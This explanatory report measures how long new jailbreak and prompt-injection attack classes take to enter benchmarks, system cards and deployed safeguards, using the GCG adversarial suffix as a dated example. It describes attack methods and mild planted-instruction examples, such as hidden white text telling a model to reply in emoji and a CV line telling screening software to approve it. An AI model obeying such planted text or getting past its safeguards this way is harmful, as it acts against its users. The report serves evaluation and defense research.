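# How long new attacks on AI models take to enter standard evaluations and defenses

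## Attacks on language models and the places where they are tested

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece (a token) at a time, what should follow the text it has received. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do agents, which let a model read web pages, open files and send email on someone's behalf. Developers train the models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or malware, and often add filters. An attack on a language model is an input that gets past these protections or makes the model act against its user's interests. Most attacks are ordinary text, so anyone who can type can try one.

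Researchers and hobbyists regularly publish new attacks. Developers, academics and government institutes publish test results on how well models resist attack. A test covers only the attacks its makers knew about and chose to include, so a newly published attack may work for some time on models whose test results don't cover it.

### Why text can work as an attack

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares this weakness to one in old telephone networks, which carried control commands on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. AT&T fixed the problem by moving the commands to a separate channel, which language models do not have.

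SQL injection is a similar problem in databases. An attacker types database commands into a form field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this with queries that force the database to treat anything in the field as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between instructions and data.

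Developers use tags to label the parts of the text a model reads, marking one stretch as the user's message and another as the output of a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much these tags matter. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. On passages of the model's own reasoning, the classifier's average probability that the text was reasoning was 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words. The style of the text therefore had more influence than its tag. The gardening test used one small open model from OpenAI, but Ye and colleagues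 found the same pattern in other models.

Training is the other part of the explanation. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, pointed out that a model's safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the enormous, varied body it learns to read from. The model can therefore understand kinds of input, such as encoded text, that it has not been trained to refuse. They called this mismatched generalization. They also described competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing conflicts with the first two goals. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on all 32 requests in a set drawn from the developers' own safety testing.

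Those models are long out of date, but Wei and colleagues also predicted that making models larger would not solve the problem, and later evidence mostly supports this. Xander Davies leads attack testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk covering models up to GPT-5, he reported that more capable models resisted attacks only somewhat better. The large gains came from companies that put effort into particular safeguards.

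### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce what its safeguards should refuse. The user is the attacker. In a mild example from Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 refuses to tell a user which tools would cut down a stop sign, but answers when the request is reworded.

In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in text that an application passes to a model, and the victim is whoever relies on the application. Security researchers call the injection indirect when the text sits in a web page, an email or a tool result. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024) gives a harmless example in which a web page carries white text on a white background that tells any model reading it to reply only in emoji. A visitor who asks a browser assistant about the page gets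 emoji back without seeing why. In a more serious example from David C, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two examples. In the first, Alice, a jailbreaker, manipulates a model into giving her information it should withhold. In the second, Charlie, a seller, alters his product page so that a shopping assistant recommends his goods to Bob, who has done nothing wrong and may never notice the manipulation.

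People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection after SQL injection, has complained. By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. Rossi and colleagues use the term more loosely. Their opening example of a prompt injection is a user coaxing ChatGPT into explaining how to hot-wire a car, which is a jailbreak by Willison's test. Ye and colleagues also count jailbreaks that imitate a more trusted speaker as injections. The choice of term matters in practice because a company can learn very little from a good score against jailbreaks about whether its email assistant will obey a stranger's email.

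### One prompt, or a family of them

An attack class is a family of attacks that share one mechanism. An attack instance is one prompt or input in that class. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally defines nearly the same distinction. There, an instance is a transformation of one harmful request into one new prompt, and a jailbreaking method is a process for generating such transformations.

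A developer can block a single instance of an attack in days. In 2023, Rossi and colleagues gathered seventeen examples from papers and forums and sorted them into ten classes. Developers were patching so quickly that some of the examples no longer worked by the time the researchers tried them. The class of attack usually still works after a patch. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker has endless ways to say the same thing.

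Ye and colleagues suggest that for a class of attacks to go away, models would have to resist planted commands because they identify the text as coming from a web page, regardless of its wording. They argue that current defenses mostly rely instead on attack memorization, in which a model resists a command because it has seen many similar ones in training. If so, saying that an attack has been fixed can be misleading, because the model may resist that instance but not others in its class.

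### Four places where an attack can be taken up

**Public benchmarks.** A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets readers compare models. Academics build most of them, though some companies do too. Many of the best-known ones consist of harmful requests and a scoring method (StrongREJECT, for example, has 313 requests), and whoever runs the test decides which attacks to apply. A benchmark can therefore be in wide use for years while people keep testing it with the same old attacks.

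In **red-teaming**, people or programs try to make a system fail, and they may change their approach as they go. Developers do this in-house and also invite outsiders. Davies's team has worked with most of the leading companies, including OpenAI on GPT-5 and Anthropic on its safeguards. It reports the attacks it finds so that the companies can fix them, and it has broken every model it has tested. Red-teaming traditionally produced examples and descriptions of weaknesses, but Chouldechova and colleagues note that it increasingly produces percentages. Davies prefers a rough measure of effort. His team broke one model in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, but took more than seven hours to break another released six months later.

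A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers biological and cyber risks, responses to harmful requests and many other topics. System cards now have separate sections on attacks. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists sections on jailbreak robustness in OpenAI's November card, and his *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists one on prompt injection in Anthropic's.

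A model's developer both chooses the tests in its system card and writes the summary. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark run by the company Gray Swan. According to an outside analysis, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and the card disclosed this quietly under a reassuring headline. The analysis also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Both accounts of Mythos 5 can be true, because a model can improve on one benchmark and get worse on other tests, but someone who reads only the summary will miss the decline.

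**Deployed safeguards** are the protections that operate in the live product. Some are trained into the model, and others are separate systems around it. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes classifiers that flag prompts on sensitive subjects, after which the system either refuses or passes the request to a less capable model. The developer runs all of these protections and usually doesn't publish how many requests they block. The same model can also ship with different protections. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model, but only Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards. A test of one product therefore does not show how the other behaves. Safeguards can also block harmless requests, and Anthropic acknowledged in its September card that Fable 5.1's classifiers would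 continue to block some.

An attack does not have to pass through these places in order. When an outside tester reports an attack privately, a fix may arrive before any benchmark includes the attack. Protection may also be strong in one area and weak in another. Davies's team needed about five hours to break one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes to break it on other kinds of harmful request. He gives this difference as one reason a system card can describe a model as robust in the same week that people post its failures on social media.

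### Attack success rate

Most of these tests report an attack success rate. This is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test cases in which at least one of a stated number of attempts succeeds, and the two can differ greatly.

If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt, 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula as 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance of success per attempt and K is the number of independent attempts.

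| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |

Nguyen and colleagues observed this effect when they sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, without using any attack. Under their stricter scoring method, none of the requests counted as a success when the model gave one answer to each, but half did when it gave 100.

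Readers cannot convert a one-attempt figure into a hundred-attempt figure, because an average does not contain enough information. A model that always fails on 20 requests out of 100 and never on the other 80 has a failure rate of 20% after one attempt and after a hundred. A model that fails on every request one time in five also has a rate of about 20% after one attempt, but its rate after a hundred is nearly 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in experiments on Llama 2, where changing the sampling settings left the one-attempt rate near 20% over most of the range while the rate over 49 attempts climbed.

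Comparisons of attack success rates can easily mislead. One published study reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it used the best of 392 responses per request for its own method and a single response for the rival.

An attack's measured success depends just as much on how the answers are scored. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a second model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. They read 50 final answers from one of the target models, and 31 only translated the request back into English.

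### What a published figure leaves out

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) draws on earlier statistical work to warn that small evaluations leave wide uncertainty about an attack's success rate. If a tester makes 100 independent attempts and none succeeds, the result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. More attempts with the same attack narrow that uncertainty, but they don't measure how well an untried attack would work.

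Ye and colleagues tested an attack from a new class on six OpenAI models. According to the company's system cards, standard jailbreaks succeeded against these models 4% of the time or less. The new attack succeeded on 17 to 52% of harmful requests against the GPT-5 models and on more than 80% against the other three. The figures in the cards could be accurate and still be a poor guide for a hospital or bank that chose a model because of them. It could not tell from a low success rate whether the model resists a recent class of attack or has not yet been tested against it. How long does a new class take to get from publication into benchmarks, system cards and safeguards?

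## How the delay is measured

A delay is the date on which an attack class reaches some milestone, minus the date on which someone first published it:

delay = date of milestone − date of first publication

If researchers publish a new attack class on 1 March and a benchmark first includes it on 1 September, the delay is six months. Both dates can be chosen in more than one way, and an attack class may never reach some of the milestones.

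### The milestones

- The first dataset: someone publishes test prompts for the class, so that other people can try the attack without building it.
- The first general benchmark: a public benchmark that covers several kinds of attack includes this one. The time this takes is the benchmark delay.
- The first figure in a system card: a developer publishes a numerical result for the class, either in a system card or in the technical report that some developers publish instead. This gives the reporting delay.
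- Figures from every developer in a named group, such as the four or five largest companies.
- The first mention in a standard: a standards body names the class in a published document.
- The first deployed defense: a developer adds a safeguard to a live product, and the safeguard measurably reduces the attack's success. This gives the defense delay.

A group of developers reaches a milestone only when its slowest member does, so the date depends on which companies are included. If one company never publishes a figure, the group never reaches the milestone. Reporting delays also depend on release schedules, since a company that tests a new attack within a week may have nowhere to report the result until it releases its next model.

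### An example with dates: the adversarial suffix

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for writing jailbreaks automatically. GCG adds a string of tokens, which usually looks like gibberish, to the end of a harmful request. It runs on an open model, where it can calculate how each token in the string affects the chance that the model will begin its answer by agreeing. It uses this calculation to pick promising replacements, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. Strings found on small open models also worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers could not see. Success rates reached 84% on OpenAI's models and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude.

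The starting date is 27 July 2023, which *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) lists for GCG on its public leaderboard.

Zou and colleagues published AdvBench, a dataset of 520 harmful requests, along with the attack. If AdvBench counts as the first dataset, the delay to that milestone is zero. But AdvBench supplies the requests without the suffixes, so a tester still had to run the search to find them. Researchers did not release collections of finished jailbreak strings until 2024.

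*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), released in February 2024, appears to be the first general benchmark to include GCG. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses, using 510 harmful behaviors. They also found at least nine different test setups across ten earlier papers. The maximum length of the model's answer, which nobody had standardized, could change an attack's measured success rate by up to 30%.

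HarmBench's jailbreak strings came out on 26 February, some time after the paper, so the paper appeared between 1 and 26 February. The benchmark delay for GCG is therefore between 189 and 214 days, or about six to seven months.

Earlier benchmarks had covered jailbreaks but not GCG. Chao and colleagues point out that two of them, DecodingTrust and TrustLLM, used only fixed templates, which excludes any attack that finds its wording by search. Dating the milestone from the first benchmark with "jailbreak" in its description would therefore understate the delay for GCG.

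JailbreakBench followed around the start of April 2024, about eight months after GCG. It has 100 harmful behaviors, each matched with a harmless one on the same topic, and a public store of attack strings that includes GCG's. Chao and colleagues invited other researchers to submit new attacks. A US government repository lists the conference version of their paper under 9 December 2024, which is 501 days after GCG's publication. Using that date instead of the preprint date doubles the delay. The fairest choice is to date both papers from their first public version, since the date used for Zou and colleagues' GCG paper is also that of its preprint.

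*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey of open problems from April 2024, stated that "there are no standard evaluation suites" for jailbreaks and prompt injection. HarmBench had come out about two months earlier. The survey was up to date on attacks, since the same passage lists many-shot jailbreaking, which was new that month. The problem it described was that every paper still had its own way of deciding whether an attack had succeeded. Some researchers checked whether the answer began with a set phrase, some used a trained classifier, and some read the answers themselves. Strictly speaking, the statement was already out of date, but it fairly described what most researchers were doing. A benchmark's launch date therefore shows when people could first use it, and common use comes later.

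### When did a developer first report a result?

The reporting delay for GCG is less certain, because several documents come close to the milestone and each falls short in its own way.

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (NVIDIA, June 2024) gives a single pass rate, below 30%, for "attempted jailbreaks" as a group. That number doesn't show whether NVIDIA tried GCG on the model, or how the model did against it.

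OpenAI (2024) published the system card for its o1 models on 12 September 2024, 413 days after GCG. The card includes a chart of scores on StrongREJECT, the benchmark by Souly and colleagues. The 2024 revision of their paper tested 37 jailbreak methods, including two versions of GCG. OpenAI's card describes its attacks only as common ones from the literature, so it is unclear whether GCG was among them. For each request, OpenAI also counted only the most effective 10% of the attacks, which would be three or four if it used all 37. If GCG was never among those, a model's resistance to it could have changed greatly without affecting the score.

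Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (December 2024) names GCG. The company's red team generated suffixes on an older model, phi-3-medium, and found that they did not transfer to phi-4. The report does not give a success rate or the number of attempts.

Google may also have published an earlier figure for GCG. Chao and colleagues list the Gemini 1.5 team among the groups that used JailbreakBench's materials within two months of its release. That does not establish that Google published such a figure, but the team's work is worth checking for the first one.

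| Date | Event | Time since 27 July 2023 | Does it meet the milestone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Mazeika and colleagues release HarmBench | 6–7 months | Yes, first general benchmark |
| About 1 April 2024 | Chao and colleagues release JailbreakBench | 8 months | Yes, but HarmBench was earlier |
| June 2024 | *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* | 10–11 months | Only if one figure for all jailbreaks counts |
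| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 system card | 13½ months | Only if a combined benchmark score counts |
| December 2024 | *Phi-4 Technical Report* | 16–17 months | Names GCG, but gives no number |

Zou and colleagues shared their early results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, so those four companies are a natural choice for the group milestone. The milestone would require a separate GCG figure from each company, which OpenAI's combined score does not provide.

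Dating the first deployed defense involves more guesswork. Souly and colleagues found that the two versions of GCG worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, and suggested that developers may have trained the newer models to resist such suffixes. If that is right, the defense delay was at most ten months for OpenAI, which released GPT-4o in May 2024, and a year for Meta, which released Llama 3.1 that July. But an old suffix can fail on a new model for other reasons, and an attacker can search for a new one. Chao and colleagues warn that attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on how often a determined attacker would succeed.

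*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta published in July 2024, describes Prompt Guard, a small model that screens incoming text for jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection. This gives a firmer date, but Meta did not build Prompt Guard specifically for GCG. Other companies can also add it to their products, so its release date does not show when any given product became safer.

### Classes that are still waiting

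Some attack classes will not have reached the milestone by the date of measurement. Statisticians call these cases censored. Their delay is at least the time since publication, but its full length is unknown.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the newest large benchmark, was published in October and tested only attacks that fit in a single text message. It left out attacks on agents and multi-turn attacks, which are jailbreaks spread over several messages. Maple, Yucel and colleagues describe these omissions as limits of the current release and intend later versions to cover more. On this benchmark, a multi-turn attack from October 2023 would have a delay of at least three years, even if other benchmarks had included it long before.

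Leaving out censored cases, which have no final number, makes the average delay too short because the classes that have waited longest are the most likely to be missing. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

| Attack class (illustrative) | Status on the day of counting |
|---|---|
| A | Included after 4 months |
| B | Included after 6 months |
| C | Included after 9 months |
| D | Included after 13 months |
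| E | Still missing after 7 months |
| F | Still missing after 30 months |

The four included classes have an average delay of (4 + 6 + 9 + 13) / 4 = 8 months. Adding E and F with their delays so far raises the average to 69 / 6 = 11.5 months, which is still too low because neither delay has ended.

A better method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to study survival times. It estimates the share of classes still missing after each number of months. At 4 months, one of the six missing classes enters, leaving 5/6. At 6 months, one of the remaining five enters, leaving 5/6 × 4/5 = 2/3. Class E drops out of the calculation at 7 months because there is no data on it after that. At 9 months, one of the remaining three enters, leaving 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, or about 44%.

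By this estimate, 44% of classes are still missing after a year. Counting only the four included classes would give 25%. The estimated median delay is 9 months, when the share still missing first falls below half.

The method assumes that recent attack classes will enter benchmarks about as quickly as older ones did, which is wrong if benchmark makers have become faster or slower over the years. With only a handful of classes, the estimate is also very rough, and a single new inclusion can change it a lot. Still, the median delay or the share of classes included within a year is safer to use than the average delay, because some classes may never enter a benchmark, and a single infinite delay makes the average meaningless.

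### Where the dates go wrong

Few attacks are entirely new, so the measured delay depends on how the class of attack is defined. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the main elements of GCG already existed in similar forms, and they describe it as a simple extension of AutoPrompt, a method from 2020. The main change was to consider replacements at every position in the string, whereas AutoPrompt picks one position in advance. In their test on one open model, GCG produced the exact target text for 88% of the harmful behaviors and AutoPrompt for 25%. If the class is "automatically optimized text", it dates from 2020 at the latest, and HarmBench included it after more than three years. If the class is "optimized text that reliably breaks chatbots", it dates from July 2023, and the delay is about six months. Both definitions are reasonable, so anyone who publishes a delay should state which one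 they used.

Developers test many attacks without publishing the results, so the first public figure may come long after the first test. The reporting delay can therefore overstate how long developers took to examine an attack. If a developer is warned privately and has a fix in place by the day the attack is published, the defense delay is zero or negative.

Some benchmark makers also keep their attacks secret. Maple and colleagues drew theirs from academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, but they don't disclose which ones they chose. They want to avoid spreading working attacks and to stop developers from tuning models to the test. Approved auditors can examine the evidence, but other readers cannot check whether a particular attack, such as GCG, is in the set.

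A developer can cite a benchmark without running the attacks that come with it. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, includes HarmBench among its safety tests, with a footnote that links to HarmBench's list of harmful requests. This suggests that the developers gave the requests to the models directly, without using GCG or HarmBench's other attack methods. The report does cover jailbreaks through other test sets, including one based on 13 attack methods. Counting the HarmBench score as a GCG result would understate the reporting delay.

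A benchmark may include an attack without reporting a result for it. Maple and colleagues implemented twelve attacks but reported results for eleven, because their automatic scoring could not handle the other.

A benchmark can also change while keeping the same name. The StrongREJECT paper first appeared in February 2024, but its results on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 must come from a later revision, since neither model existed in February. Dating an attack's inclusion therefore requires finding the first version that contained it.

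A list of attack classes compiled from benchmarks includes only the attacks that benchmarks adopted. Famous attacks such as GCG are easy to trace, but an attack that a few people read about in 2023 and nobody tested again leaves almost no record. Leaving out attacks that never caught on makes the typical delay look shorter than it is, for the same reason that leaving out censored cases does.

Some attack classes, however, may be missing because benchmark makers examined them and found that they don't work. Souly and colleagues found that most of the 37 jailbreaks they tried drew poor answers from the models, and that the scores were usually far below those in the original papers. An attack dropped for this reason is no longer waiting to be included, so a careful count would record it separately from attacks that nobody has examined.

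Measuring the delay requires a list of attack classes compiled independently of the benchmarks. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) gathered some of the material for such a list in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*. They searched for every benchmark paper on jailbreaks, prompt injection or hallucination (a model's tendency to state falsehoods) published between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and 1 November 2024. They found 31 and compared them with 382 other papers on the same subjects.

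| Subject | Benchmark papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 246 |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 33 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 103 |

The 246 other papers on jailbreaks include defenses as well as attacks, so the table doesn't give the share of attacks that went untested. The papers also come from four curated reading lists, which favor well-known work. Chu and colleagues studied the quality of the benchmarks' code and how often other researchers cited the benchmarks, not how quickly benchmarks took up new attacks. They also found that only 39% of the benchmarks' code repositories ran without modification, so an attack can be in a published benchmark for some time before most people can run the test.

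To turn their collection into a dataset of delays, someone would have to check every version of each benchmark and record when each attack class first appeared. The published estimates are much less precise. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), for instance, estimates that adding a new attack to a testing framework takes "weeks or months".

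## How a published attack becomes a benchmark test

Most new attacks first appear in a research paper, sometimes with code. To turn one into a benchmark test, someone has to work out the method and write a version that runs in the benchmark's software. They then have to apply it to a common set of harmful requests, choose how to score the answers, compare the results with the paper's, and decide what to publish. Language models can now do the first two steps in about half an hour, but the rest still needs human judgment. One large benchmark took a year to go from its first draft to its first full release.

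### From a paper to working code

The details of an attack are often scattered through the paper. In *Paper2Skill*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They gave language models different parts of nine attack papers, used the output to write test prompts and tried the prompts on GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded in 33% of cases with the first 24,000 characters of each paper, and in 61% with the same amount taken from the beginning, middle and end. They also succeeded in 32% of cases with only a single paragraph of background, so a prompt that works does not prove that it uses the paper's method.

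Papers also leave out details that affect how well an attack works. Fang and colleagues converted five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the papers reported an average of 77.0%. The code added about 5 percentage points for the simplest attacks and 49 for the most complicated one. It mostly supplied small details that the papers had omitted, such as default settings. Of the 30 attacks in their main study, eight had no usable official code.

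The code then has to fit the benchmark. Each research team writes its own routines for calling models, retrying and saving results. When Fang and colleagues moved 22 attacks into one framework with shared routines, the total amount of code fell from 22,714 lines to 9,549. An engineer doing this by hand has to read the original code to find which parts carry out the attack.

### Requests, judges and reported success rates

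A benchmark applies every attack to the same harmful requests. For the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, Maple and colleagues started with about 12,000 public prompts and ran them on 12 models. They kept prompts that drew an unsafe answer from at least two models, then favored those that most models handled safely, because a jailbreak's effect shows only when the model would otherwise respond safely. Two people chose the final 264 prompts, which cover eleven kinds of harm.

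That work is done once per version of the benchmark, but other work, such as choosing an attack's settings, is repeated for each attack. Most attacks have several settings. Maple and colleagues tried the documented settings on about 15 separate prompts and three models, and kept the ones that succeeded most often.

Scoring can also delay a new attack's entry into a benchmark. Benchmarks usually rely on a language model as the judge, and people must label some answers by hand to check it. Maple and colleagues used 859 labeled answers. Nine people labeled the first 40, and one person labeled the rest. Two attacks joined the benchmark after the labeling had ended, so none of the labeled answers came from them. Anyone who adds an attack late must either wait for new labels or trust a judge that nobody has checked on that attack.

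The engineer then checks whether the attack works as well as its paper reported. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the published success rates, partly because papers define success differently. Newer models may also resist an old attack, and an attack tuned to one model may fail on others. A low score could therefore result from any of these, or from a mistake in the engineer's code.

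### Deciding what to publish

MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret, but Maple and colleagues still had to decide which results to publish. They treated each decision as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They gave developers 14 days' notice, showed preliminary results to outside experts and consulted child-safety specialists in Europe and North America.

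The child-safety specialists had said that each model's results on child sexual exploitation would be useful to organizations that respond to it. Maple and colleagues still withheld each model's results on each kind of harm because they could not yet give a margin of error that included the judge's mistakes. A weak judge can therefore delay both a test and the publication of its results.

### What automation speeds up

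Fang and colleagues built Jailbreak Foundry, a system that uses three language models to turn a published attack into a benchmark test. The first reads the paper, and any code, and writes a detailed plan of the attack. The second writes a program from the plan. The third checks the program against the plan line by line and sends back corrections. These last two steps repeat until the third model accepts the program or the system reaches a limit. The system then runs the attack under the conditions in the paper and compares its success rate with the paper's.

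Converting each of the 30 attacks took 28.2 minutes on average, and 82% of runs finished within an hour. The reproduced success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but this understates the errors because rates that were too high offset rates that were too low. The average gap, regardless of direction, was 5.7 points. Six of the 30 reproduced rates were off by more than 10 points, and the errors ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high.

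The procedure also favored an average difference near zero. If a converted attack fell more than 10 percentage points short of its published success rate, another AI agent tried to repair it. These repairs cut the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. No similar step corrected attacks that succeeded more often than their papers reported. One of these succeeded 88% of the time, against 68% in its paper, partly because the new version retried more persistently. That version may test a model better, but it differs somewhat from the published attack.

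Fang and colleagues included only papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench. Those attacks already ran on a common set, so the sample leaves out papers whose attacks would have been harder to fit to one. The system also doesn't handle attacks that use images or need access to a model's internals, as the suffix attack GCG does. The 28 minutes count only from the start of a conversion, and some of the attacks, which date from October 2023 to December 2025, had been public for two years by then.

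Even so, the results show why a larger and newer collection of attacks is useful. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, two attacks from late 2023 never succeeded, while one from October 2025 succeeded 94% of the time. The model would have received a perfect score on a benchmark with only the two older attacks. An attack from June 2025 also failed every time, so age doesn't fully explain the difference.

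Wu and colleagues built a system that turns an attack paper into a structured set of instructions, called a Skill, instead of writing a new program for each attack. A language model later follows the Skill to write the test prompts. Converting a paper took about 33,000 tokens, compared with the 3.86 million that Fang's team reported for Jailbreak Foundry.

Across six attacks, Wu and colleagues measured an average success rate of 72.65%, almost the same as the 72.86% in the original papers. Results for individual attacks differed much more from those papers. An attack based on styles of language succeeded 65.5% of the time, 37.5 points above the rate in its paper, and one that builds up a request through low-risk messages succeeded 53% of the time, 34 points below. Ignoring direction, the average gap was almost 17 points, about three times the gap in Jailbreak Foundry, though the two studies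 used different attacks. Wu and colleagues ran each attack only once, and they counted the roughly 10% of planned tests with no clear result as failures of the attack.

Much of the saving also disappears when the tests run. Writing the prompts for each test case took about 70,000 tokens, twice as many as converting the whole paper took. The system prepares all the messages of a conversation in advance, so it cannot reproduce attacks that adapt after each reply.

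Both systems make it much easier to try an attack soon after publication. Someone still has to decide which papers to convert, what counts as a success and how far the measured success rate can acceptably differ from the published one. Fang and colleagues point out that automated conversion also brings a new risk, because a paper or its code could contain a prompt injection aimed at the models that read it.

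### A year from draft to first full release

The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and universities that develops AI benchmarks, shows how long the other steps can take. MLCommons published the draft version, v0.5, in *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) on 15 October 2025 and planned the full release for the first quarter of 2026. A classification of jailbreaks, v0.7, followed in February 2026. Version 1.0 came out in October 2026, at least six months late. In the meantime the group had classified attacks, selected requests, collected human labels, built a new judge and consulted on what to disclose, none of which Jailbreak Foundry does.

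Both versions test each model twice, first with plain harmful requests and then with the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks. The main result is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

In v1.0, the share of unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%.

| | v0.5, October 2025 | v1.0, October 2026 |
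|---|---|---|
| Text models tested | 39 | 8 |
| Plain requests | 1,200 | 264 |
| Attacks on text models | Templates and encodings | Eleven attacks from seven categories |
| Attacks on models that read images | Two, on five models | None |
| Average Resilience Gap, text models | 19.81 points | 7.57 points |
| Unsafe answers the judge missed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe answers the judge flagged | 29.7% | 37.9% |

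The smaller gap in v1.0 does not show that models became more resistant, since the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. The three smaller models in v1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the figure for v0.5. The average fell because of the five larger models, three of which gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognized the jailbreaks and refused, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or given answers that the judge could not read. Only the first would be a sign of good safeguards.

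Readers also cannot use the judge's published error rates to correct the benchmark scores. If the judge had wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers in the benchmark, as it did on the hand-labeled sample, the measured share of unsafe answers would have been at least 37.9%, but it was 18.65% under attack. The judge must therefore have made such errors less often on the benchmark. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe-answer rates as precise and consider the relative grades more reliable.

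All eight models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Companies that offer closed models may forbid adversarial testing in their terms of service, and sending them the prompts could expose the secret test set. For these reasons, v1.0 does not cover the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. It also excludes images, multi-turn attacks and agents, so faster conversion would not add those kinds of attacks to the benchmark.

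### Coverage in name only

A benchmark can include a class of attack and still test very little of it. The MLCommons classification divides jailbreaks into eight categories and 17 narrower mechanisms. Each of the eleven attacks in v1.0 is assigned one mechanism, so together they cover at most eleven of the 17. One category's only attack was the one the judge could not score, so that category has no result.

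In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) found a larger problem in tests of prompt injection. Their classification, PIAtlas, sorts attacks by how the planted text gets a model to comply. The text can rely on the instruction itself, imitate a trusted source, disguise the wording, give a reason to comply, invent a situation or role, or dictate the form of the answer. An attack can combine several of these six mechanisms. A language model labeled 8,663 attack templates, and its labels closely matched those of one of the researchers on a sample of 300.

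The table gives the percentage of templates in four common agent benchmarks that use each mechanism. The last column covers a sample of entries to LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people tried to get planted emails past the defenses of a simulated assistant.

| Mechanism | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | InjecAgent | ASB | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
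| Imitating a trusted source | 94% | 82% | 20% | 40% | 76% |
| Disguised wording | 8% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| A reason to comply | 89% | 64% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| An invented situation or role | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Dictating the form of the answer | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 12% |

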